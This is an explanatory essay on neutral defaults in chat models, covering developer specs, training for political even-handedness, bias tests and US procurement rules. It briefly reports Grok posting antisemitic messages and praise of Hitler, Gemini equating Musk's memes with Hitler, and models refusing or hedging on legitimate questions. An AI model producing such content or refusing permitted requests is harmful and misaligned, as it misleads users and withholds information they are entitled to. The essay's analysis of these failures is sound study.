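# Neutrality as the default in chat models: factual accuracy and the treatment of contested viewpoints

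## What a neutral default is and what is claimed for and against it

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that writes replies to what a person types. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall estimates from a survey that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. When a question is contested and nobody has asked for a particular stance, the model usually withholds its own view and answers in hedged or balanced wording. Developers deliberately train models to have this neutral default.

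Defenders say the neutral default keeps answers accurate and trusted by people with different politics. Critics say it makes settled facts seem uncertain and leaves out minority positions. The two sides often mean different things by "neutral" and have different kinds of questions in mind.

### Defaults and requests

A default is what the model does when neither the user nor the developer of the app has expressed a preference. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, describes defaults as "overridable starting points". Users cannot override hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb. Some defaults are easier to override than others. A model may adopt a relaxed tone because a user writes that way, but only an explicit instruction can override objectivity, because OpenAI thinks a shift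 in factual stance should be transparent.

The neutral default applies to "Should there be a carbon tax?" (a tax on fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release), while "Write me a speech in favour of a carbon tax" gets a speech. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) does not treat such a speech as a departure from neutrality. The paper turns interviews with senior experts about what makes an answer neutral into rules for an automated judge of AI answers about the news. Under those rules, a model that argues a side on request has stayed neutral, and a model that refuses has failed. Neutrality on this account depends on the request as well as the answer, so the same paragraph in praise of the tax is fine in a requested speech but slanted as a reply to an open question.

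It is less clear how much a user's request can change. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that personal settings change how ChatGPT communicates the facts but not the facts themselves, while the 2026 commentary allows for a user who explicitly wants "a different factual stance". The default still matters a great deal, because nobody can write instructions for everything. Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) points out that a system with many users has to answer thousands or millions of controversial questions that its makers never foresaw.

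### Four meanings of "neutral", and refusal

Neutrality can mean at least four things. A model can withhold its own opinion. It can use even wording, avoiding terms that favour one side. It can hedge, adding caveats, statements of uncertainty or counterarguments to a claim. It can also give balanced coverage, setting out the case for more than one side. An answer can do some of these without the others, as three invented replies to the carbon-tax question show.

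| Reply | Own opinion withheld | Even wording | Hedging | Both sides covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supporters say that a carbon tax makes polluters pay for the harm they cause." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "I would vote for one, though I could be wrong, and a lot depends on how the government spends the money." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Supporters want polluters to pay up at last. Opponents are clinging to cheap petrol." | Yes | No | No | Yes |

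The last reply contains no "I think", yet nobody could miss which side it favours.

Real models can also open an answer neutrally and then take a side. Stray asked one of Meta's small Llama models whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and regenerated the answer until there were three different ones. Two of them opened by calling the matter complex and promising an objective analysis. One then concluded that the war was not a genocide, and the other that it might well be. Only the third set out arguments for both positions and gave no verdict. A reader who took the cautious opening as a sign of neutrality would have been wrong about both answers that had it, though three answers from one very small model can only illustrate the problem.

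Developers now treat these habits as separate targets. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores models separately on five faults: presenting political opinions as their own, covering one side selectively, amplifying the slant of the user's question, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and declining to answer without good reason. The first three turned up most often and the last two rarely, so a model can do well on one form of neutrality and worse on another. OpenAI also notes that emphasis and framing can introduce bias even when every fact is correct. Anthropic similarly aims for Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terminology, present several perspectives where there is no consensus, and be factually accurate on any topic. Accuracy is a separate aim, and meeting the others does not guarantee it.

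A fifth option is to refuse to answer. A refusal takes no side in its wording, and users can see that the model has declined. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that full neutrality is out of reach and counts refusal among the workable approximations. The paper also notes that refusal frustrates people and can leave members of a minority group without information about their own rights, and that a model that refuses one side's questions more often than the other's has a bias that no single answer reveals. It distinguishes refusal from avoidance, where the model says something related but doesn't answer the question. For example, a model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might reply that schools serve children between 5 and 18. If it instead reports the current share, it may seem to endorse that share.

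### Settled, open and value questions

Which of these habits is appropriate depends on what the user has asked. Consider three questions about the climate.

- Are humans causing global warming? This is a settled question. The evidence has answered it.
- How far would a given carbon price cut emissions? This is an open question. It has a right answer, and better evidence could supply it, but the evidence has not done so yet.
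- Should there be a carbon tax? This is a value question. It turns on what people care about, such as how much cost they will accept now for the sake of people later, or how far they want the state to steer what others buy. Two people could agree on every fact about emissions and still vote differently.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) relied on the difference between fact and value to design a large study of how Americans rate AI answers. They chose 20 policy issues on which values divide people, looking for questions like "do you favor carbon taxes?" rather than "is climate change occurring?" Goldfarb and colleagues build a similar distinction into their judge, which sorts questions by type and applies a different standard to each. A "should" question calls for a balanced presentation that does not steer the reader. If a question contains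 a false premise, the model has to correct it without overdoing the correction. Treating a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one counts as a failure of neutrality, although critics usually present this as a result of neutrality.

In practice, these kinds of question are mixed together. People may oppose a carbon tax because they think it would do little for emissions, which is an open question, or because they think humans have no part in warming, which is known to be false. A good answer to the value question therefore has to be firm about the settled facts, uncertain about the open ones and even-handed about the remaining disagreement over values.

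A neutral default also has to separate settled questions from contested ones, and people disagree about how. Hall thinks the model should say so when the evidence is overwhelming, and lay out the perspectives when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on competing values. Hall concedes that deciding when evidence is settled is "enormously difficult". Stray's 2025 essay gives more weight to how many people hold a view, or how much is at stake. By that test, a fringe belief that has become consequential for enough people should be heard, so that it can "fail on the merits". The two tests agree about most questions but differ where many people reject something that the evidence has settled, which is where a neutral default can do the most damage to accuracy.

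### The claim for accuracy

The accuracy argument for neutrality is that a model that takes no side has fewer chances to make claims it cannot support. No body of evidence establishes that there should be a carbon tax, so a model that says there should be one goes beyond the evidence. On an open question, a single estimate may be wrong, so it is easier to defend an answer that gives the range of serious estimates and explains why they differ. Fisher and colleagues also argue for neutrality because it is hard to know which viewpoint is best and reasonable people can disagree. They add a moral reason, that neutrality leaves people free to decide for themselves.

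The argument is stronger because there are so many questions. A developer who wanted a model to hold correct opinions would need one on every dispute in every country. Stray's example is which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. The researcher Emillie de Keulenaar found that models answered this differently in Armenian and Azerbaijani. It seems obvious that everyone should get the same answer, but it is much harder to say what that answer should be.

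Neutrality is also meant to build trust, since an accurate answer does little good if half its readers dismiss the source. Stray and colleagues see the purpose of neutrality as earning legitimacy and trust on both sides of a conflict, and they think one source that everybody trusts is better than several that hostile groups trust separately. They want only some widely used AI systems to be neutral, not all of them. Having to earn trust from both sides may also improve accuracy. If people on each side care about evidence, they will object to an answer that leaves out an important fact or contains a fallacy.

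Hall offers some evidence that people want this. In a study with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Americans read models' answers to contentious political questions and rated their slant and quality. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality scores to the answers that were rated unslanted, though partisans preferred a slant towards their own side to a slant the other way. The researchers had chosen questions with no clear right answer, so the result supports neutral answers to value questions. It doesn't show whether people would also prefer an even-handed answer about the cause of global warming, or whether a model should give them one.

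### The claim of flattening

Critics begin with that last case. Suppose a model replies that many scientists attribute warming to human activity while others dispute this. Both halves of the sentence are true, but together they mislead, because a reader who knows nothing else will picture two camps of similar strength. Media researchers studied this fault, called false balance, in newspapers long before chat models existed. Fisher and colleagues warn of it under the name "both-sidesism" and add that the quality of the available information can differ between viewpoints, so a model that insists on presenting material for each side may have to use worse material for one of them. On a settled question, the argument for accuracy therefore counts against neutrality, since a model that holds back avoids no error and omits a true statement it could easily support.

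The best-known example is from February 2024. A user asked Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler, and Gemini answered that both were bad and that each person would have to decide. Hall recounts that Google fixed the problem quickly. One answer from an old model is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the failure can also occur on value questions, since some moral comparisons are not seriously in dispute.

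A second complaint is that balancing two sides leaves out much of the range of opinion. On a carbon tax, for example, some supporters want the revenue returned to the public and others want to spend it on railways. Some people who care about the climate would prefer regulation, or a cap on emissions with permits that firms can trade. Some opponents reject only the tax, while others reject any climate policy. An answer with one paragraph for each side loses most of these differences. An answer that looks for the middle does no better because, as Fisher and colleagues say, moderate views are themselves a political position. Neutrality may also favour the status quo, since only new ideas need an advocate.

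The obvious remedy is to include more views, but Fisher and colleagues expect that trying to cover everything would make answers long and tiring and add irrelevant material. Somebody also has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable enough to include. Some flattening is therefore probably unavoidable in an answer short enough to read, and the dispute is over which views a model leaves out and whether the reader can tell.

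### Two older models of neutrality

Broadcasters and encyclopedia editors faced these problems first. In the United States, the Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required holders of broadcast licences to cover controversial issues of public importance and to air contrasting views on them, though not necessarily for equal amounts of time. The justification was that frequencies were scarce, so listeners could not count on finding opposing views elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, and the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), abolished it in 1987.

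The main criticism was that the second duty undermined the first. A station that aired a contested view might have to find room for a reply, and the easiest way to avoid this was to air neither. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, reporters complained that the doctrine deterred them from covering controversial issues. Pew Research Center writes that the FCC came to a similar view in the 1980s, when it held that cable television had eased the scarcity and that the doctrine might be keeping broadcasters away from important subjects. Toro's *Fairness Doctrine (Historical Development And Update)* reports that some scholars take the growth of talk radio after the repeal as evidence that the doctrine had suppressed speech. That inference is fairly weak, since the radio business was changing in the same years. But a similar incentive can arise with chat models. If developers penalise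 slanted answers but not refusals, refusing is the safe choice, which is a good reason for OpenAI to count unjustified refusals as a form of bias.

Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy deals with the weight of evidence more directly, though an early version did not. In a January 2002 draft, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger wrote that articles should represent all sides of a dispute fairly and never "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". He still regards this as the ordinary meaning of neutrality. The present policy includes a rule of due weight, which requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence there. Editors must also state uncontested facts as facts, without attributing them to anyone. On the question about warming, the 2002 wording would have prevented editors from saying who was right once they accepted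 that there was a dispute. Under due weight, they can say that humans are causing the warming, and dissenters get little or no space.

Due weight is a fairly good answer to false balance, but it does less for minority positions because it follows the sources, which can be wrong. Jimmy Wales, the other co-founder, said in 2003 that a view held by only a tiny minority does not belong in Wikipedia, even if it is true, except perhaps in a side article.

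Applying the policy also takes judgement. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, broke it down into eight requirements, including proportionate coverage, separation of fact from opinion, restraint about fringe views and an impartial tone. They gave these requirements to four AI models and had each rate the same articles about 1,394 politicians, taken from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9 per cent of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25 per cent neutral.

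A chat model also differs from an encyclopedia in that it writes for one reader at a time. Wikipedia's article on the Earth can leave the flat-Earth view out for all its readers. Stray agrees that constant hedging about a round Earth would be tiresome, but would have a model include the best flat-Earth arguments for a user who believes them, hoping that the arguments for a round Earth prove more convincing. Stray thinks it would be disrespectful to leave out the user's own view.

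## How developers specify, train and test neutrality

In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) uses "Is the Earth flat?" as an example of a factual question, on which the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Anthropic, Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok, have published their own aims. A company still has to train its model to follow its rules and test whether the training worked, and the published tests are much narrower than the rules.

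### OpenAI's rules on objectivity

OpenAI's rule separates moral questions from factual ones. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, and it decided itself where that exception begins. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, the model should clearly state that these are wrong.

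When a topic has several significant views, OpenAI says the model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is close to Wikipedia's due weight policy, but it combines two criteria that conflict when many people reject what the evidence has established. OpenAI probably intends evidence to take priority in that case, as its instruction about factual questions suggests, but the sentence about dividing attention is ambiguous.

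OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" on questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. A plain yes passes, but a reply that opens by calling the question complex fails. Adding a perspective that the user didn't ask for can also be a way of promoting it. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the failing reply talks at length about the nation's unfinished work and marginalised communities, and OpenAI objects that this implies there is a correct way to celebrate.

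Under a separate rule, the model should generally argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked, including that cities should limit buildings to three storeys or that Stalin was a good leader. The approved Stalin answer mentions the millions of deaths before making the argument. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", OpenAI treats refusal to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda in itself, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. A model asked for the story of Tiananmen Square fails if it declines, or if it describes the square's parades and monuments but leaves out the massacre of 1989.

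### What users and developers can override

Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels since September 2025 have been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. The hard rules are at the top two levels. The objectivity and opinion-spectrum rules are at user level, so changing them takes an explicit instruction. The rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing.

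Suppose a user mentions having voted Republican for thirty years and then asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The remark suggests what the user would like to hear, but it isn't an instruction, so the model should still give the case for and against. If the user adds "answer as a conservative would", the model should do that instead. In the April edition, OpenAI (2025) explained that a model could in theory work out from general principles how to be neutral while helping someone explore political ideas. OpenAI writes such defaults down because working them out each time would make the model's behaviour less predictable.

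Developers who build apps on the model have the same power, and this is probably the weakest part of the scheme. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has instructed the model to speak as an opponent of affirmative action. A user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", and the approved answer is a flat no, followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer has changed the default. The rules are stricter for OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT. Third parties who customise it must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI has also committed never to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT through system messages, which are instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users normally don't see.

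### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented a first draft in May 2024. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed its defaults in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. They already included "Assume an objective point of view", but also "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In the draft's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the approved reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. By October 2025, the spec treated a very similar reply as a violation when a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind". The model should now give arguments for taxes rather than decline to convince anyone. The two cases differ, since the second user asked for persuasion, but OpenAI had clearly moved towards letting models argue.

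Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from the February 2025 edition, including those on the opinion spectrum and on off-limits topics, neither of which was among the 2024 defaults. In September 2025 OpenAI revised some of the wording on truth-seeking after gathering public input, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The 2026 change matters for accuracy because a slanted question often contains a factual claim, and a model that balances opinions about the claim leaves it unchallenged.

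The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec is from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and human agency. The approach to neutrality seems to have changed little. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) writes in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default, and that users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint but the model should not adopt one by guessing at their preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This makes the limit on guessing more important, because a model with a year of someone's chats may be able to infer how they vote.

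Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority basically intact. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in a hard case. The older example about tall people has the same weakness, since people mostly need guidance on questions where one side thinks the evidence has settled the matter and the other side doesn't.

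### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. On politics, though, the two companies want much the same behaviour. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on all sides. Claude should withhold its own opinions mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, and Anthropic explicitly rules out false balance.

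OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether a model should say it has opinions. In one of OpenAI's approved answers on affirmative action, the model begins by saying it has no opinions on the subject. Anthropic lets Claude acknowledge that it has a view but decline to share it. Anthropic's approach seems more candid, since researchers keep finding political leanings in models' answers, but a reader who learns that Claude is withholding a view may start looking for it.

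Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 was much shorter and more open about trying to correct a political lean. Meta wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. It wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either. Meta reported that refusals on debated topics had dropped from 7 per cent in Llama 3.3 to below 2 per cent, and that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as its predecessor. It described that rate as comparable to Grok's, which suggests Grok was the competitor it wanted to match.

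xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, the instructions that its models receive before each conversation. Versions from July 2025 directed Grok to look for sources representing all parties on current events, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company withdrew the last of these from Grok's account on X within days, after the account had posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI blamed outdated code that had added further instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering. Even without that failure, the instruction about the media is a strange kind of neutrality, since it has the model discount one class of evidence before reading it.

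### How training rewards a trait

A system prompt is quick to change, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that it can substantially affect Claude's answers but is not foolproof. The company therefore also uses character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that better match written traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

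Anthropic described the general procedure in 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. Claude writes a variety of user messages that are relevant to the trait, such as questions about taxes or abortion.
2. With the trait in view, Claude writes several answers to each message.
3. Claude ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait.
4. A second model, called a preference model, learns from these rankings to give any answer a numerical score.
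5. In further training, the chat model writes answers, receives the scores as rewards, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well.

In the usual version of the fourth step, developers fit the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts which one the ranker would prefer. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that B ranks above A is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

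Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88 per cent. Suppose answer A to the carbon-tax question ends by recommending the tax, while answer B only explains what each side expects from it. The ranker prefers B because A sounds liberal. After many such comparisons, the chat model tends to write like B even without a reminder in its prompt.

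This trait doesn't mention truth, which could cause problems on settled questions where a person's answer suggests their party. Many Americans would guess that someone who says flatly that humans are causing global warming is a liberal, so a vaguer reply might earn a higher reward. Anthropic has other aims that could counter this incentive, including factual accuracy on any topic, and another trait limits Claude's reticence to issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". Whether accuracy prevails depends on how strongly the training rewards each aim, and the published list of traits doesn't include weights. The possible incentive isn't evidence that Claude hedges about warming.

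The published aims also conflict in places. One trait is that Claude does not produce rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views. In the same post, Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, well enough that supporters would recognise it as theirs. An essay that meets this standard might well change somebody's mind. Anthropic calls the process experimental and says it revises the traits regularly.

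OpenAI has no single training method for all the behaviour in its Spec, and it gives several reasons why its models fall short of the document. Training can lag behind a new edition or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, which is a particular problem for neutrality. It might learn to weigh the evidence, or it might learn to mention two sides whenever a topic sounds political. Both habits produce the same answer about gun control but very different answers about vaccines. Some researchers instead train for consistency by rewarding similar treatment of mirrored requests, but that would not distinguish between the two habits either.

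This is why Alan Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow the published rules. OpenAI has started to do this with the tests presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which try to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI interprets the results as a real and broad improvement over time, partly inflated because it tested older models against newer rules. A few examples per rule are too few to show much about how models handle politics, so both OpenAI and Anthropic have built larger tests for that.

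### OpenAI's test of political bias

For its test, OpenAI chose 100 topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes, and wrote five questions on each, about 500 in all. Their wording ranges from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. In the neutral question on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user declares that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't at the border. In the charged liberal version, the user calls border enforcement racist and mentions dying children.

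OpenAI then had its own model, GPT-5 thinking, grade each answer for five faults, including voicing personal opinions and refusing without good reason. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to show what objectivity should look like and used them to check the grader, but even these did not score zero under the strict rubric.

The worst bias scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias, while charged questions produced moderate bias, so a test without charged questions would have missed most of it. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

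OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the answers it counts are about things like recipes, code or homework. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 1 per cent of the political ones, which is still a large number of conversations given how many people use ChatGPT.

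The scores are also becoming outdated. According to the schedule in OpenAI's release notes, all four models in the test had been removed from ChatGPT by the end of August 2026.

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic compares answers in pairs. Its test sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, for example one for an essay defending the Democrats' approach to healthcare and one defending the Republicans'. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The nine types of task included persuasive essays, stories, jokes, and questions about what research supports a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

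- Even-handedness is whether both requests get a helpful answer with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, through caveats, expressions of uncertainty or counterarguments.
- Refusals are answers in which the model declines to help.

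| Model | Tested with a system prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less reliable because Claude's system prompt instructed it to behave in the ways Anthropic wanted, while GPT-5 ran with no system prompt and low reasoning effort. Gemini also had no prompt and came first, so prompts can't explain the whole ranking, but a gap of five or six points could easily depend on the set-up.

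Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent, Grok 4 in 34 per cent and Llama 4 in 31 per cent. Anthropic first published 28 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected the figure eleven days later. A higher figure is not obviously better, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want many caveats. Under Goldfarb and colleagues' standard, a one-sided essay is neutral if the user requested it.

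Refusals were rare, at close to zero for Grok 4, 3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 5 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 9 per cent for Llama 4. Meta had reported a rate below 2 per cent for Llama 4 on its own questions. Both numbers may be right, since the two companies asked for different things, so a refusal rate means little unless the reader knows which questions were used.

### Models grading models, and the missing measure of truth

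One objection to both tests is that a model grades the answers. If the grader shares a bias with the model being tested, it will treat that bias as neutral. OpenAI's test is more open to this objection because GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers, and OpenAI itself wrote the reference answers it used to check the grader.

Anthropic did more to meet the objection by regrading a sample with other models. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's grades matched GPT-5's in 92 per cent of cases and Opus 4.1's in 94 per cent, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time. Sonnet also ranked two competitors above itself, so it was not simply favouring its own style. This is fairly good evidence that the results don't depend on one company's grader, but weaker evidence that they are correct. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text,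 and these models applied the same instructions, so they could agree and still all miss a slant that a conservative or a socialist would notice at once. Human ratings, which outside researchers have used in their tests of slant, are noisier but closer to what users perceive.

More seriously, neither test scores factual accuracy. Anthropic's main measure rewards similarly strong evidence on both sides, which is sensible for questions of value. But suppose one user requests an essay arguing that humans are warming the planet and another requests one arguing that they aren't. A model can score perfectly by giving both essays equally strong evidence, but only by inventing evidence for the second or weakening the first. An honest model looks biased because it has less evidence to present in the second essay.

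OpenAI's rubric handles this somewhat better. It penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and it does not count factual disagreement as dismissing the user. A model can therefore correct a false claim without losing points, though it gains none for doing so. The grader also has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is often what is in dispute. OpenAI excluded answers that use web search from the test. Those answers depend on which sources the model picks, and a biased selection could affect accuracy as much as the wording could.

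Anthropic acknowledges most of the other limits. Its test mainly covers US politics, uses short prompts with one reply each, and gives every topic the same weight regardless of how much the public cares about it. The company writes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. The scores provide fairly convincing evidence that leading models in late 2025 treated most opposing requests alike in tone and effort, but very little evidence about whether the answers were right.

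### The US government's two requirements

In July 2025 US President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

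The order cites real failures, including a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders when it drew them. Those images were inaccurate as well as slanted. Another model produced an answer saying that misgendering someone would be wrong even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Spec contains almost the same question, and the only approved answer is that misgendering would be acceptable. In cases like these, meeting one of the two conditions helps meet the other.

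The order's conditions can also conflict. If a true statement is strongly associated with one party, a cautious supplier may soften it to look neutral, and the order does not specify which condition comes first. The order also takes a side by naming one position on diversity programmes as its example of dogma, since whether those programmes are a good idea is largely a question of values. Its text does forbid manipulation in favour of any ideology, as supporters can point out, but a company hoping for a federal contract can see which kind of slant the government is watching for.

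The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance requiring agencies to write both principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into contracts for language models. Agencies must also obtain basic documentation from suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and its limits, and a way for users to report bad answers. If an agency needs more, it can ask how the developer trained and tested the model. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance sets no pass mark for neutrality, so agencies depend heavily on what suppliers disclose. Tests like those of OpenAI and Anthropic are an obvious choice for suppliers to submit, but an agency that relied on them would learn more about a model's neutrality than about its truthfulness.

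### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think that no developer could make a model fully neutral. What counts as neutral depends on the observer, and the same policy can be moderate in one country and radical in another. Bias also enters through the training text, the choices developers make in training, and the way people phrase their questions, so removing it from one of these leaves the others. The reference answers in OpenAI's test fit this view, since the company wrote them as models of objectivity and they still scored above zero for bias. A strict rubric could produce the same result.

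The paper also questions whether full neutrality would always be desirable. A model that stayed neutral about everything would have to be neutral about slavery, and no major developer wants that. But the paper borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so falling short of full neutrality is no reason to stop trying. It proposes eight techniques for approximating neutrality, which apply at different scales.

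| Where it applies | Technique | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer |
| A single answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information without addressing the dispute |
| A single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents the range of reasonable views |
| A single answer | Output transparency | The model takes a position but flags its bias |
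| A whole system | Uniform neutrality | The system treats all viewpoints by the same rule |
| A whole system | Reflective neutrality | The system leans with each user, and so favours no group of users overall |
| A whole system | System transparency | The developer discloses the system's biases and how it works |
| All available systems | Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among models with different leanings |

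Developers have in effect already chosen among these approaches. OpenAI's Spec rejects refusal and avoidance on controversial topics and makes reasonable pluralism the default on moral questions. Paired Prompts measures uniform neutrality. Publishing a Spec, a constitution or a system prompt is a form of system transparency, but these documents describe intentions, so a user who wants to know how a model actually leans also needs test results.

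Reflective neutrality, in which a model agrees with whoever is talking to it, is the technique OpenAI has most clearly tried to keep off by default. Such a model would favour no party but could still be wrong in half its conversations. That is a good reason to require an explicit instruction before the model changes its stance, especially now that it can remember who it is talking to.

If different models lean different ways, no single company has to find the centre. A user could consult both Grok and Claude, for example, if one leaned one way and the other another. But most people probably won't, and will settle on the model that already agrees with them. Stray and colleagues would prefer at least some widely used systems that both sides trust, which still requires someone to write answers that both sides accept.

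## Whether hedged wording tells the reader what is true

Hedging is the habit in the neutral default most directly connected with accuracy. When a model is unsure, the word "probably" gives the reader information that a flat statement would leave out. But hedging can also be a way to avoid offending anyone, and the wording may look much the same.

A chat model might say of a carbon tax, "It would probably cut emissions, but estimates vary because nobody knows how quickly drivers would switch to electric cars." This hedge identifies what is unknown, and better data on drivers would remove it. The model might also say, "Many scientists believe that humans are warming the planet, though this is a sensitive subject and views differ." The evidence already shows that humans are warming the planet, so this hedge would disappear only if everyone in the audience agreed.

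A model that hedges to avoid offence will hedge on political topics, whether or not its answer is likely to be right. Avoiding offence gives no reason to hedge about an obscure drug interaction, even though the model may well get it wrong. It can also hedge one party's claims more often than the other's. Cautious wording therefore serves accuracy only if models hedge more when they are more likely to be wrong.

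### Calibration and information

Calibration is the match between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model makes a hundred statements with 70 per cent confidence, about seventy of them are true. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

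$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of that group that is right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is its average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with 90 per cent confidence and 40 with 60 per cent confidence. In the first group 45 are right, which is 75 per cent, and in the second 24 are right, which is 60 per cent. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, and a perfect score is 0.

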